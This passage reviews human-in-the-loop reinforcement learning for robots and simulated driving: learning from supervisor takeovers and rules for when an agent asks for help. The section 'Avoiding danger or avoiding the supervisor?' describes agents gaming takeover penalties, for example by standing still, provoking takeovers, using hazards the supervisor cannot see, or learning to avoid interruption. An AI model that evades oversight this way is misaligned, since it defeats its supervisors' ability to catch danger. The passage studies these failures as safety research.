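After about 200,000 steps (11 hours) of simulated driving, the agent reached its destination without help in 85% of test episodes, compared with 86% for the policy that had supervised it. With the driving reward set to zero, so that it learned only from takeovers, the agent still succeeded in 79%. It can evidently learn most of what it needs for this task from takeovers alone. In a small trial with a human supervisor, the agent reached 90% success after 15,000 steps.

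EGPO also comes with a bound on the risk during training. If the supervising policy acts unsafely with probability at most ε per step, the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most

ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

where K is the size of the largest set of actions that the supervisor accepts in any state. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 0.5, it equals 7,050ε, so the supervisor would have to act unsafely less than once in 7,050 steps to keep the expected number below one. Its main use is to show that training is only as safe as the supervisor, and Peng and colleagues confirmed in experiments that weaker supervising policies led to more costly training.

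Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, put a person in the supervisor's place and removed the driving reward altogether. Their method, HACO, maximises

E[Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a)]

The first term is a stand-in for ordinary value. Training raises Q for the actions the person chose during takeovers and lowers it for the agent's actions the person overrode. The policy's entropy, H(π), is higher when the agent varies its actions more, so this term encourages exploration. Q_int is the predicted total of future takeover costs.

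The cost of a takeover depends on how much the agent and the person disagree:

C(s, a_n) = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖)

where a_n is the agent's action and a_h the human's, both written as vectors. Suppose the agent accelerates straight ahead, which is (0, 1) if the first number is steering and the second is acceleration. If the supervisor brakes, (0, −1), the cost is 2. If the supervisor accelerates just as hard but also steers left, (−1, 1), the cost is about 0.29. The agent pays only at the first step of each takeover, because that is where its action provoked the supervisor.

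### Fifty minutes at the wheel

Li and colleagues tested HACO in a driving simulator. In each run, one person sat with hands on a steering wheel for about 50 minutes while the car took 30,000 steps. The person was in control for 8,316 of these on average, or 28%. That share fell as training went on, but the person still had to supervise for the full 50 minutes.

In the table below, a safety violation is a collision with another vehicle or an obstacle. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained here without a supervisor. IWR is a version of imitation learning that gives takeovers extra weight.

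| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Violations per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.8 | 4% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 1.5 | 64% |
| SAC with collision penalties | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82% |

HACO had about 90 times fewer collisions than SAC for the same test success, mostly because it needed 33 times fewer steps. Its collision rate per step was only about three times lower. The supervisor therefore improved safety mainly by shortening the period in which the agent drove badly. SAC's average rate also includes the later part of a long run, so its early rate was probably higher.

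Thirty collisions in 50 minutes is one every 100 seconds, with an attentive person holding the wheel, which would be intolerable in a real car. The comparisons of human-supervised methods also rest on few runs, with three for HACO and one each for HG-DAgger and IWR.

How often and how long a person takes over also affects how much the agent learns. When supervisors intervened less often and drove for longer each time, HACO's test success fell to 40%. Frequent short corrections gave the agent more examples of its own errors, and they add little work for a supervisor who is already at the controls.

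### Spreading one correction over many states

Even with frequent corrections, takeovers cover only a small part of the agent's experience. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use the rest of it to spread what the agent learns from them. Their method, PVP, fixes the values at each step of a takeover by minimising

[Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]²

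The human's action gets a value close to +1 and the agent's overridden action a value close to −1. Other states get their values through temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each value to agree with the value of what comes next:

[Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)]²

This formula contains no reward. The agent's unsupervised driving has no labels, but it shows which states follow which. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads directly to a state worth +1 gets a value of 0.99, and one ten steps earlier gets about 0.90. The agent thus learns to head for situations in which it can predict what the supervisor would do. The researchers applied the method in grid worlds, two driving simulators and the game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

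The seemingly simpler method of giving a reward of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the agent's leaves only the +1 rewards usable. The algorithm can learn from a reward only if the state that followed the action is known, and nobody knows what would have followed an action that the supervisor prevented. The agent can then collect the +1 rewards by behaving badly enough that the supervisor always drives. In a preliminary experiment with such rewards, the agent learned nothing useful, however much the person helped.

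RLIF, a 2023 method by Luo, Dong and colleagues, avoids this problem by using only actions that the agent carried out. Its reward is −1 when an action leads the supervisor to take over and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then minimise takeovers without copying the supervisor, which helps if the supervisor is better at noticing trouble than at fixing it. However, badly timed takeovers make the reward less accurate.

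*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), a successor to PVP, also uses each correction more than once. Suppose a car drifts towards a traffic cone and the supervisor steers left. The algorithm predicts the next L states the car would have passed through if it had followed the agent's action. For the current state and each predicted state, it records that steering left is better than what the agent proposed. If L is 10, a takeover of 20 steps yields 220 comparisons instead of 20.

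These extra comparisons concern states the car never had to enter, so the agent can learn about the approach to a collision without getting close to one. Using them assumes that the same correction suits every predicted state, which becomes less plausible as L grows. The system also shows the supervisor the predicted path before each stretch of driving, so the supervisor can decide whether to take over with less guessing about what the agent will do next.

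### Learning on real robots

Practice on physical robots is slow, and each attempt takes up someone's time. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms to do jobs such as inserting memory cards, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. Their system, HIL-SERL, treats each takeover as a demonstration and does not penalise it. The reward is 1 when a classifier recognises from camera images that the task is complete, and 0 otherwise.

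HIL-SERL trains on takeovers more often than on other practice data by storing them in two collections. The first collection starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the second holds everything the robot does during practice. Each training batch draws half its examples from each collection. Suppose that after some practice the first holds 2,000 steps and the second 20,000, and that both include the same 1,000 steps of takeovers. Takeovers are then 5% of the practice data but about 27.5% of each batch.

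The algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. It can therefore use the person's actions early on and later replace them with better ones it discovers, which an agent that only copies the person cannot do.

Robots trained with HIL-SERL completed all 100 test attempts at nearly every task, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training for most tasks and six hours for the timing belt. Imitation baselines averaged 50%. For most tasks, the baseline was HG-DAgger, trained with the same number of episodes and a comparable number of takeovers. The share of steps under human control fell to zero during HIL-SERL training but did not fall consistently under HG-DAgger. On three tasks, the researchers also tried 200 demonstrations with no takeovers. Success was then 48% for inserting a memory card, zero for assembling a car dashboard and 100% for flipping an object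 in a pan, so the need for takeovers depended on the task.

Each task required a person's time throughout training. The person also spent about five minutes collecting examples for the classifier, gave the initial demonstrations, and in some tasks reset the objects by hand. Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that finish the task for the robot, because these make it overestimate how well it is doing, especially early in training.

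The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on success because the main measurements are success, speed and takeovers rather than dangerous events. A low-level controller limited the robot's movements during contact, so part of the protection would have been there without a supervisor. The memory cards and other computer parts did survive training, and the assembled computer started up. Even after 100 successes in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could be up to about 3%.

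### When the corrections are poor

All these methods depend on people taking over at sensible moments and doing something useful. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked both assumptions. Eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL's method. This produced about 200,000 steps of data. The researchers separately trained a strong policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge what the people did.

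The quality of the robot's latest action barely predicted when people took over. Recent progress was a better predictor, since people tended to step in after the estimated value had stopped rising for a while. This is a problem for methods like RLIF, which penalize the last action before a takeover. If the robot has been stuck for 20 steps, the last step may be no worse than the others.

Even so, the timing of interventions was hard to predict. The best model, based on stalled progress, caught 61% of the steps at which people intervened, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted actually happened. A model based on the quality of the latest action caught 45%, and 11% of its predictions were right.

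The corrections were only somewhat better than the robot's choices. The person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant. In 30% of takeovers, the person moved the robot further from its goal. By the same estimates, a person's corrective action left the robot, on average, about three times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have. For ordinary demonstrations, the figure was 1.9 times.

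These figures probably make people look somewhat worse than they were. People were scored against a policy that has its own way of doing the task, so someone who grasps an object from the other side can score badly with a good plan. Participants also worked from two camera views on a screen. Because a stalled arm in a simulator endangers nobody, the study provides little evidence about how people react to imminent harm. It still weakens the case for treating a takeover as a reliable example of what to do.

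The method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, Q-OIL, therefore treats takeovers as hints about where to explore. It adds a bonus b to the reward for each step of a takeover. The obvious risk is that the bonus spreads backwards through temporal-difference learning, so that getting stuck becomes attractive because help follows. To prevent this, Q-OIL learns two value functions. Q_task uses only the task reward, and Q_opt, which guides the policy, has the target

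r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The bonus b is 0 outside takeovers. The next state's value comes from Q_task, which contains no bonuses, so a bonus raises the value of the person's action but not the value of the robot's mistake before it. As takeovers become rare, the bonus loses its influence and the task reward dominates again. A weak imitation term also nudges the policy towards the person's actions.

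In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack after picking it up. With Q-OIL, it succeeded in 15 of 30 test attempts after 17 takeovers in training. With a method that combines imitation and reinforcement learning, it never succeeded, even after 36 takeovers. In another test, which involved pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other method in three of ten. People controlled 11% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 24% with the other method.

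Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, instead let the agent decide how seriously to take each correction. Their method pulls the policy towards the human's action and away from the overridden one, with a strength β that depends on the state. Where a person has intervened, the target for β is

σ(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_agent))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two actions look equally good, the target is 0.5. If the human's action looks better by 0.5, it is 0.62, and if it looks worse by 0.5, it is 0.38. The target thus weakens a poor correction without discarding it. In states without takeovers, training pushes β towards zero.

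The researchers compared several methods on a real robot arm, measuring how often each succeeded without human help. One of these methods, SILRI, trains a separate network to imitate the human corrections.

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
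| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |

HIL-SERL evidently does not repeat its near-perfect results on every task and training budget, though the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. HACO ignores the task reward, an approach that worked in a driving simulator but failed in this comparison.

In another test with the sandbag, supervisors only moved the arm out of unsafe areas and did not steer it towards the goal. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. OHP-RL thus made better use of corrections that take the supervisor less effort.

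### Avoiding danger or avoiding the supervisor?

An agent penalized for takeovers may find ways to reduce them other than becoming safer. When Li and colleagues replaced HACO's graded penalty with a flat penalty of 1 per takeover, the car never left its starting point in tests. They attribute this to slow human reactions. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be steering out of trouble, so the penalty falls on the right action. The agent then cannot work out which kinds of driving are acceptable, but it never receives a penalty for standing still.

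Removing the takeover cost failed just as badly. Cars trained without it, using either HACO or EGPO, drove straight at the edge of the road because that made the supervisor take over, and the supervisor's driving received high values. Neither car completed a test drive on its own. These methods therefore need some way to discourage takeovers.

Part of the answer lies in the learning algorithm. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, compared how two standard algorithms respond to interruptions that carry no penalty of their own. Both estimate the value of an action from the reward plus the value of what follows:

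Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next

Suppose a robot arm can reach a shelf by a short route worth 0.9 or a long one worth 0.8. The supervisor stops the arm on half of its trips along the short route, and those trips earn nothing. Sarsa learns from what happened, including the interruptions, so it values the short route at about 0.45 and switches to the long one. Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow, so it keeps the value at 0.9 and continues to take the short route. Interruptions therefore don't change the policy Q-learning learns, as long as it still has enough opportunity to try every action. Sarsa needs a modification to achieve the same result. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to other algorithms. Some completely ignore changes to their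 actions, and others try to varying degrees to avoid changes that reduce their reward.

Whether indifference is desirable depends on why the supervisor stepped in. If people's hands are often on the short route, the arm should learn to take the long route, and Sarsa does. But if the supervisor happens to stand near the short route, Sarsa has learned to avoid the supervisor. HACO and RLIF deliberately give up indifference by penalizing takeovers, which makes any algorithm, including Q-learning, learn to avoid them. This is reasonable if the supervisor steps in whenever there is danger and seldom otherwise.

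However, the penalty covers only dangers that the supervisor notices. If one risky shortcut is in plain view and another is hidden behind a cupboard, the agent is penalized only for using the visible one, which gives it a reason to use the other. None of these experiments tested for this directly, but the Road Runner agent in Saunders and colleagues' work found a gap in its Blocker in much the same way. PVP has a related weakness, since Peng and colleagues treat the absence of a takeover as approval, even if the person was briefly not paying attention.

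Designers can limit the problem in several ways. HACO grades its penalty, so an agent that was already doing roughly what the person did next receives little or no penalty. EGPO sets a limit and stops pushing the agent to reduce takeovers once they are rare enough, whereas a fixed penalty per takeover always rewards reducing them further. Adding a task reward discourages the agent from standing still. HIL-SERL and Q-OIL use no penalty and rely on the task reward to teach the agent to manage alone. This removes the incentive to hide mistakes from the supervisor, but it also removes a warning about dangers that don't affect the task.

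Counting dangerous events separately from takeovers is the most direct check of what an agent has learned. HACO's agent had no access to the simulator's collision count, so that count is a fair test. Takeovers fell during training, but on unfamiliar roads without a supervisor the car averaged 0.79 collisions per episode, against 0.16 for a human driver. It also drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, which Li and colleagues attribute to supervisors slowing the car whenever they took over.

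## What should make an agent ask for help?

The methods that learn from takeovers still need a supervisor to watch the whole time. If the agent asks for help instead, it needs a rule for when to ask.

### Weighing a mistake against an interruption

The basic rule compares the expected cost of acting alone with the cost of asking. If p is the probability that the agent's next action is a mistake, the agent should ask when

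p × C_error > C_ask

Suppose a mistake by the kitchen arm counts as a loss of 1,000 and a request for help as a loss of 5, measured in the same unit. The arm should then ask whenever p, the probability of a mistake if it acts alone, is above 5/1,000, or 0.5%. At p = 2%, acting alone has an expected loss of 20, four times the loss from asking. At p = 0.1%, the expected loss is only 1, so the arm should act without asking.

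*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of classifiers that can decline to answer, traces the field back to work by Chow and Hellman in 1970. Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a penalty of c to declining. A classifier with two possible labels declines if neither has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this doesn't require exact probabilities. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

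An agent likewise needs a good estimate of p only near its threshold. But when mistakes are serious, the threshold is very low, and very small probabilities are the hardest to estimate. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which applies the same rule to language models, models a badly calibrated agent as one whose estimates are all off by a fixed amount. Suppose the arm makes 1,000 decisions, 900 with a 0.01% risk of a mistake and 100 with a 2% risk, and the supervisor's answers are always right.

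| Arm's estimate of its risk | Requests | Cost of requests | Expected cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 2 percentage points too low | 0 | 0 | 2,090 | 2,090 |
| 0.5 percentage points too high | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

An error of half a percentage point is enough to make the arm ask every time. The arm would need about 600 decisions without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate was below 0.5%. If the penalty for a mistake is 1,000,000, as it might be for one that injures someone, the threshold drops to 0.0005% and the number of decisions needed rises to 600,000.

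The supervisor can also be wrong, and *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the helper's reliability in the threshold. If the supervisor errs with probability h, and such an error costs as much as one of the agent's own, the agent should ask when

p × C_error > C_ask + h × C_error

With h = 1%, the arm's threshold rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) analyzes whether a robot that has failed at a task should choose a repair itself or ask a person first. In its example, any repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question adds 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's own diagnoses are right 40% of the time, its expected penalty is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the expected penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The two options are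 equal at 59% accuracy. That threshold would be 82% if a question added only 1, and if a question added 10, the robot should never ask.

A learning agent rarely has a reliable estimate of p, so researchers use signals that are easier to measure and tend to rise when a mistake is likely.

### Predicted disagreement with the expert

One such signal is how far the agent's action would differ from an expert's. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built it into an extension of DAgger called SafeDAgger. They define the deviation in state s as

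ε(s) = ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖²

where π is the agent's policy and π* the expert's. A second network, the safety policy, learns from labelled examples to predict whether ε(s) exceeds a threshold τ. It can then make this prediction while the car is driving, without consulting the expert. If it predicts a large deviation, the expert takes over, and the agent trains on the expert's actions in those states.

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a car-racing simulator. The expert was a rule-based controller with access to the positions and speeds of the other cars, while the agent had only a camera image. They set τ to 0.0025, which corresponds to a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. About 22% of the initial training examples were above this threshold.

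An agent trained only on recordings drove poorly by itself. With the safety policy, it drove perfectly on the test tracks, and the expert was in control 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the agent drove perfectly without help. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of training examples, so SafeDAgger's advantage came from choosing more useful states to label.

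But disagreement with an expert is a poor measure of danger. Two good drivers may steer differently on an empty road, while a small difference beside a wall can cause a crash. A single threshold for disagreement is therefore too strict in some places and too lax in others. Zhang and Cho also measured only steering, so a car that kept its lane but failed to brake behind a lorry would count as agreeing with the expert.

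The safety policy's mistakes are also hard to correct. The expert labels only the states that the policy flags, so when the policy misclassifies a dangerous state as safe, it receives no label that would correct the error.

### Disagreement among several networks

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, added a signal based on the agent's own uncertainty, which they call doubt. The agent consists of K networks trained on the same task. Its action is the average ā of their proposals, and its doubt is the variance of those proposals:

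σ²(s) = (1/K) Σ (a_k − ā)²

If five networks output steering angles of 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.10, the average is 0.10 and the variance is 0.00004. If they output 0.4, −0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and −0.2, the average is still 0.10, but the variance is 0.1, which is 2,500 times larger. Because the networks fit the same examples, their outputs tend to be similar in situations close to those examples and to differ in situations far from them. High variance therefore suggests an unfamiliar situation.

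EnsembleDAgger lets the agent act only if its uncertainty and its deviation from the expert's action are each below a set threshold. Menda and colleagues first tested each condition separately on a simulated pendulum that the agent had to balance upright. The uncertainty condition let the agent act near states it had been trained on, while the deviation condition also let it act in scattered and often dangerous regions where its action happened to match the expert's. In a second test on a simulated running robot, the uncertainty condition produced a better agent than the deviation condition for the same loss of performance during training. Using both conditions was always more cautious than using only one.

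The full rule saves the supervisor little work. *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that the supervisor has to provide an action at every step, because the deviation can't be measured without one. An agent that relies on doubt alone can act without the supervisor's input in familiar situations.

Low doubt does not guarantee safety, because familiar situations can be dangerous. Menda and colleagues assume that experts stay away from danger, so states unlike the expert's are more likely to be risky. They acknowledge that this fails at bottlenecks, where the expert has to pass close to danger to complete the task. A kitchen arm that has lifted a hundred cups past the edge of the same shelf will have low doubt there, even if it has little room. The networks can also share a mistake. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, all five networks may learn to average the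 two and drive straight into it.

### Fewer and longer takeovers

If any of these signals hovers around its threshold, control passes back and forth between agent and supervisor. SafeDAgger is prone to this because it uses the same prediction to start and end a takeover. Each switch takes up the supervisor's time, which was the reason for LazyDAgger's burden formula.

LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to decide when control changes hands. The robot asks for help when the predicted deviation between its action and the supervisor's exceeds β_H, and it takes control back only when the deviation falls below a lower value, β_R. It doesn't need a prediction to decide when to take control back, because it can compare its proposed action with what the supervisor is doing. During training, the method also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the robot gets examples from a wider range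 of states. This noise would be risky for a robot arm working close to people.

Hoque and colleagues tried LazyDAgger on three simulated walking and running robots, with a trained program as the supervisor. LazyDAgger needed 46% to 79% fewer switches of control than SafeDAgger. The researchers then had a real robot flatten, align and fold a piece of cloth with a person on call. This experiment tested only the rules for asking for help and returning control, without further learning or added noise.

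| Rule | Successes in 10 attempts | Switches | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

LazyDAgger needed more human actions than SafeDAgger but far fewer switches of control between the agent and the supervisor. If a switch takes as long as ten actions, the supervisor spends the equivalent of 253 actions with LazyDAgger and 564 with SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger takes less of the supervisor's time whenever a switch takes longer than 0.28 of an action. It also worked better, because SafeDAgger often took control back before the person had got the cloth past the difficult stage.

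In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot never asked for help, even though its actions differed greatly from the person's. Three of SafeDAgger's failures had the same cause. A better rule for ending takeovers would not prevent these failures, because no takeover ever started.

### Novelty, risk and a fixed budget

ThriftyDAgger addresses bottlenecks by adding an estimate of risk. Hoque and colleagues give the example of moving a fork close to someone's mouth, which may be familiar to the robot but still leaves little room for error. The robot measures novelty by the disagreement among five networks, as in EnsembleDAgger, and risk by

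Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) estimates the discounted probability that the robot will complete the task by itself. It calls if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It takes control back when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median of earlier states.

The supervisor sets these thresholds indirectly, by choosing a budget α, the share of steps on which each signal may trigger a call. The thresholds are the (1 − α) quantiles of novelty and risk over the states visited so far. If α is 1% and the robot has visited 10,000 states, it calls when a new state would rank among the 100 most novel or the 100 riskiest. The two signals can trigger calls on different steps, so the total can approach 2%. In one experiment, novelty triggered calls on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

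In that experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either novelty or risk lowered the 73 to 49. With a person on call, ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded in all 20 attempts.

Part of this advantage probably comes from extra data. ThriftyDAgger's takeovers were long, and people performed about 4,150 actions during its training, compared with about 1,700 for HG-DAgger. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of how well the robot chose when to ask for help.

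A study with ten participants gives better evidence about the burden on people. In each 350-step session, a participant supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task and played a card-matching memory game whenever no robot was calling for help. With HG-DAgger, participants had to watch all three robots continuously, so they did not play the game.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found | Ring tasks completed |
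|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | – | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure, including how well participants did their own work. Participants also reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. Even with ThriftyDAgger, the robots stood idle for an average of 26 steps while waiting for help.

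The risk estimate measures only the chance of not finishing the task, so a robot arm that reliably delivers its cup gets a low estimate even if it swings past someone's face.

A fixed budget makes the supervisor's workload predictable, but it isn't tied to how dangerous the agent is. If a robot needs help in 10% of situations but can ask in only 2%, it will go without help in most of them. A nearly perfect robot with a 1% budget will ask for help in its riskiest 1% of situations, even though these may be harmless. Under the expected-cost rule, the number of requests depends on the risk. Some designers may still prefer a budget because the expected-cost rule can produce more requests than one supervisor can answer.

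### Situations the agent cannot leave

Another approach is for the agent to ask for help when it is stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) calls a state irreversible if the agent cannot get back from it by itself, for instance after a robot arm has knocked an object off the table. A person can still put the object back, so irreversibility in this sense is much milder than a catastrophe.

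PAINT trains a classifier to estimate the probability R(s) that a state is reversible, and the agent asks for help when R(s) falls below 0.5. A person then resets the scene and labels the steps since the last reset. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can use binary search to find the first irreversible state. They start by checking the middle of the run. If that state is reversible, the first irreversible state comes later. Otherwise, it is that state or an earlier one. Repeating this on the remaining half each time takes about 15 labels for a run of 25,000 steps.

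The agent also learns to avoid getting stuck. Irreversible states receive a reward slightly below the lowest the task can give, R_min − ε, at every step from then on, so their value is

(R_min − ε)/(1 − γ)

If R_min is 0, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, that is −10. Temporal-difference learning then lowers the value of actions that lead there.

In two simulated tasks with robot arms, PAINT made 80 and 124 calls for help, or about one every 25,000 steps, and the calls became rarer as training went on. Other methods needed up to 15 times as many. PAINT used about 1,000 labels in one task and 2,100 in the other. With a simulated runner that could fall on its back, it needed around 750 resets and about 8,700 labels. A version that received a label at every step needed a similar number of resets but would have required 3 million labels.

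PAINT greatly reduces the supervision an agent needs, but the agent asks for help after it is already stuck. That is soon enough if it has dropped a mug, but too late to prevent a collision. If the classifier misses the problem, the agent can also stay stuck for a long time with nobody watching. Xie and colleagues warn that this may happen when irreversible states first appear late in training. In one test, the agent moved at random after concluding that it was stuck, which helped the classifier by giving it more varied examples, but a real robot beside a person should stop instead.

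### Learning where the expert would step in

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, tried to directly predict when the expert would decide to intervene. They describe two cases in a driving simulator where an ensemble's uncertainty was misleading. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the expert wanted to intervene, but the uncertainty stayed low. On a bend that the agent could already handle, the uncertainty triggered a request for help.

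Their method, AIM, learns a function Q(s, a) that should be high where the expert would intervene. Its signs are the reverse of PVP's, with the expert's action a_h labelled −1 and the agent's action a_r labelled +1 if it differs enough from the expert's. The loss for these labels is

J_AIM = E[(Q(s, a_h) + 1)²] + E[f(a_r, a_h) · (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²]

where f is 1 if ‖a_r − a_h‖² > ε and 0 otherwise. The states come from the expert's takeovers, and a_r is what the agent would do there now. Once the agent has learned the right action for a state, f becomes 0 and the +1 label disappears. Doubt measures only how familiar a state is, so it can stay low even while the agent keeps making the same mistake there.

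A second loss, J_TD, is the same temporal-difference loss that PVP uses. It spreads these values to states in which the expert never intervened, so the agent can ask for help before it reaches a state where it would go wrong. Training minimises J_AIM + J_TD. Removing J_TD lowered test success from 0.82 to 0.57.

The agent calls the expert when Q(s, a_r) > β, where β is the (1 − δ) quantile of Q over the states in which the agent has driven itself. With δ = 0.05, Q exceeds β in only 5% of those states. The expert hands back control when ‖a_r − a_h‖² is at most ε, the average squared difference over the expert's data. The expert watches the first two runs in full and decides when to intervene, which provides the initial examples.

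Like ThriftyDAgger's thresholds, β is relative, so 5% of the stored states always lie above it. The agent can still call less often over time if it stops getting into the kinds of situation that make up that 5%. This happened on a simple test road with traffic cones and a roadblock. After 2,000 steps the AIM agent called only near the obstacles, and after 4,000 it no longer called, while ThriftyDAgger still called near the obstacles.

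In the main driving test, each method had 2,000 "expert-involved steps". These include all the steps the expert watches in methods where the expert decides when to intervene, but in methods where the agent asks for help, they are the steps on which the expert provides an action.

| Method | Who decides | Expert actions | Total steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |
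| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 |
| EnsembleDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 |
| PVP | Expert | 400 | 2,000 | 0.62 |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 |

AIM's agent came close to the expert, which scored 0.84. But the expert was a neural network trained for 20 million steps, and no people took part. Unlike a person, a network reacts instantly, never tires and can take over in mid-bend without first working out what is happening. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrations may be faulty.

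The ranking also depends on how much effort watching takes compared with steering. AIM ranks first if watching a step takes as much effort as an expert action. If watching is easy and steering is tiring, PVP looks much better, because it needed about a fifth as many expert actions. AIM's car also drove more than 5,000 steps with nobody watching, while the expert watched every step of PVP's training. On a real road, those unwatched steps could matter more than any effort saved. Cai and colleagues trained every agent by plain imitation to compare the rules for intervening, so PVP's score may not reflect its own way of learning from takeovers.

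### Will asking do any good?

All these signals measure the agent's condition, not whether the supervisor can help. If a robot is stuck in a tunnel and its operator has no better idea of the way out, calling wastes the operator's time. The expected-cost rule accounts for this through the helper's error rate, but a single rate for all situations is crude because operators may be good at finding a way round an obstacle and bad at dealing with a faulty sensor.

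In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to take this into account. The robot explores unfamiliar terrain, and a remote operator can place waypoints for it to follow. At each step, it either continues alone or asks for help. A network learns to estimate the long-term value of both choices from the robot's recent movement, its progress and a map of its surroundings. The network also learns to predict scores for how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after getting help.

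The training data came from 134 simulated runs with recorded interventions, cut into more than 99,000 overlapping stretches of 100 steps. Jiang and colleagues added variety with a model of how novices and experts place waypoints, based on 27 people from an earlier study. The robot learned entirely from these records, without calling for help by trial and error.

The reward is +1 for a step on which the explored area grows and −1 for one on which it doesn't. If the robot calls, the operator helps and progress follows, the reward is

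1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δarea))

where Δarea is the extra area explored. This comes to between 6 and 11. If help brings no progress, the reward is −1. A call that the operator ignores earns −1 if the robot then makes progress alone and +1 if it stays stuck.

This formula counts all the progress that follows a call as a benefit of the call, including any that the robot would have made anyway, and it has no separate penalty for using the operator's time. To check whether help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without it. On average, the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

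In simulation, they compared the learned policy with three others. The first, a fixed rule, called for help when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The second, a score-based rule, called for help when the robot's predicted progress without help was low and the predicted benefit of help was high enough. The third, LinUCB, is a standard method for learning which choice works best in each context, without considering later consequences. They tested each policy in 100 runs, half with simulated experts and half with simulated novices.

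| Policy | Area explored, expert / novice (m²) | Recovery time, expert / novice (s) | Area per call, expert / novice (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 199 / 190 | 71 / 101 | 8.3 / 4.7 |
| Score-based | 219 / 205 | 44 / 64 | 14.6 / 10.8 |
| LinUCB | 224 / 206 | 39 / 57 | 16.8 / 13.2 |
| Learned policy | 232 / 217 | 29 / 41 | 21.1 / 16.7 |

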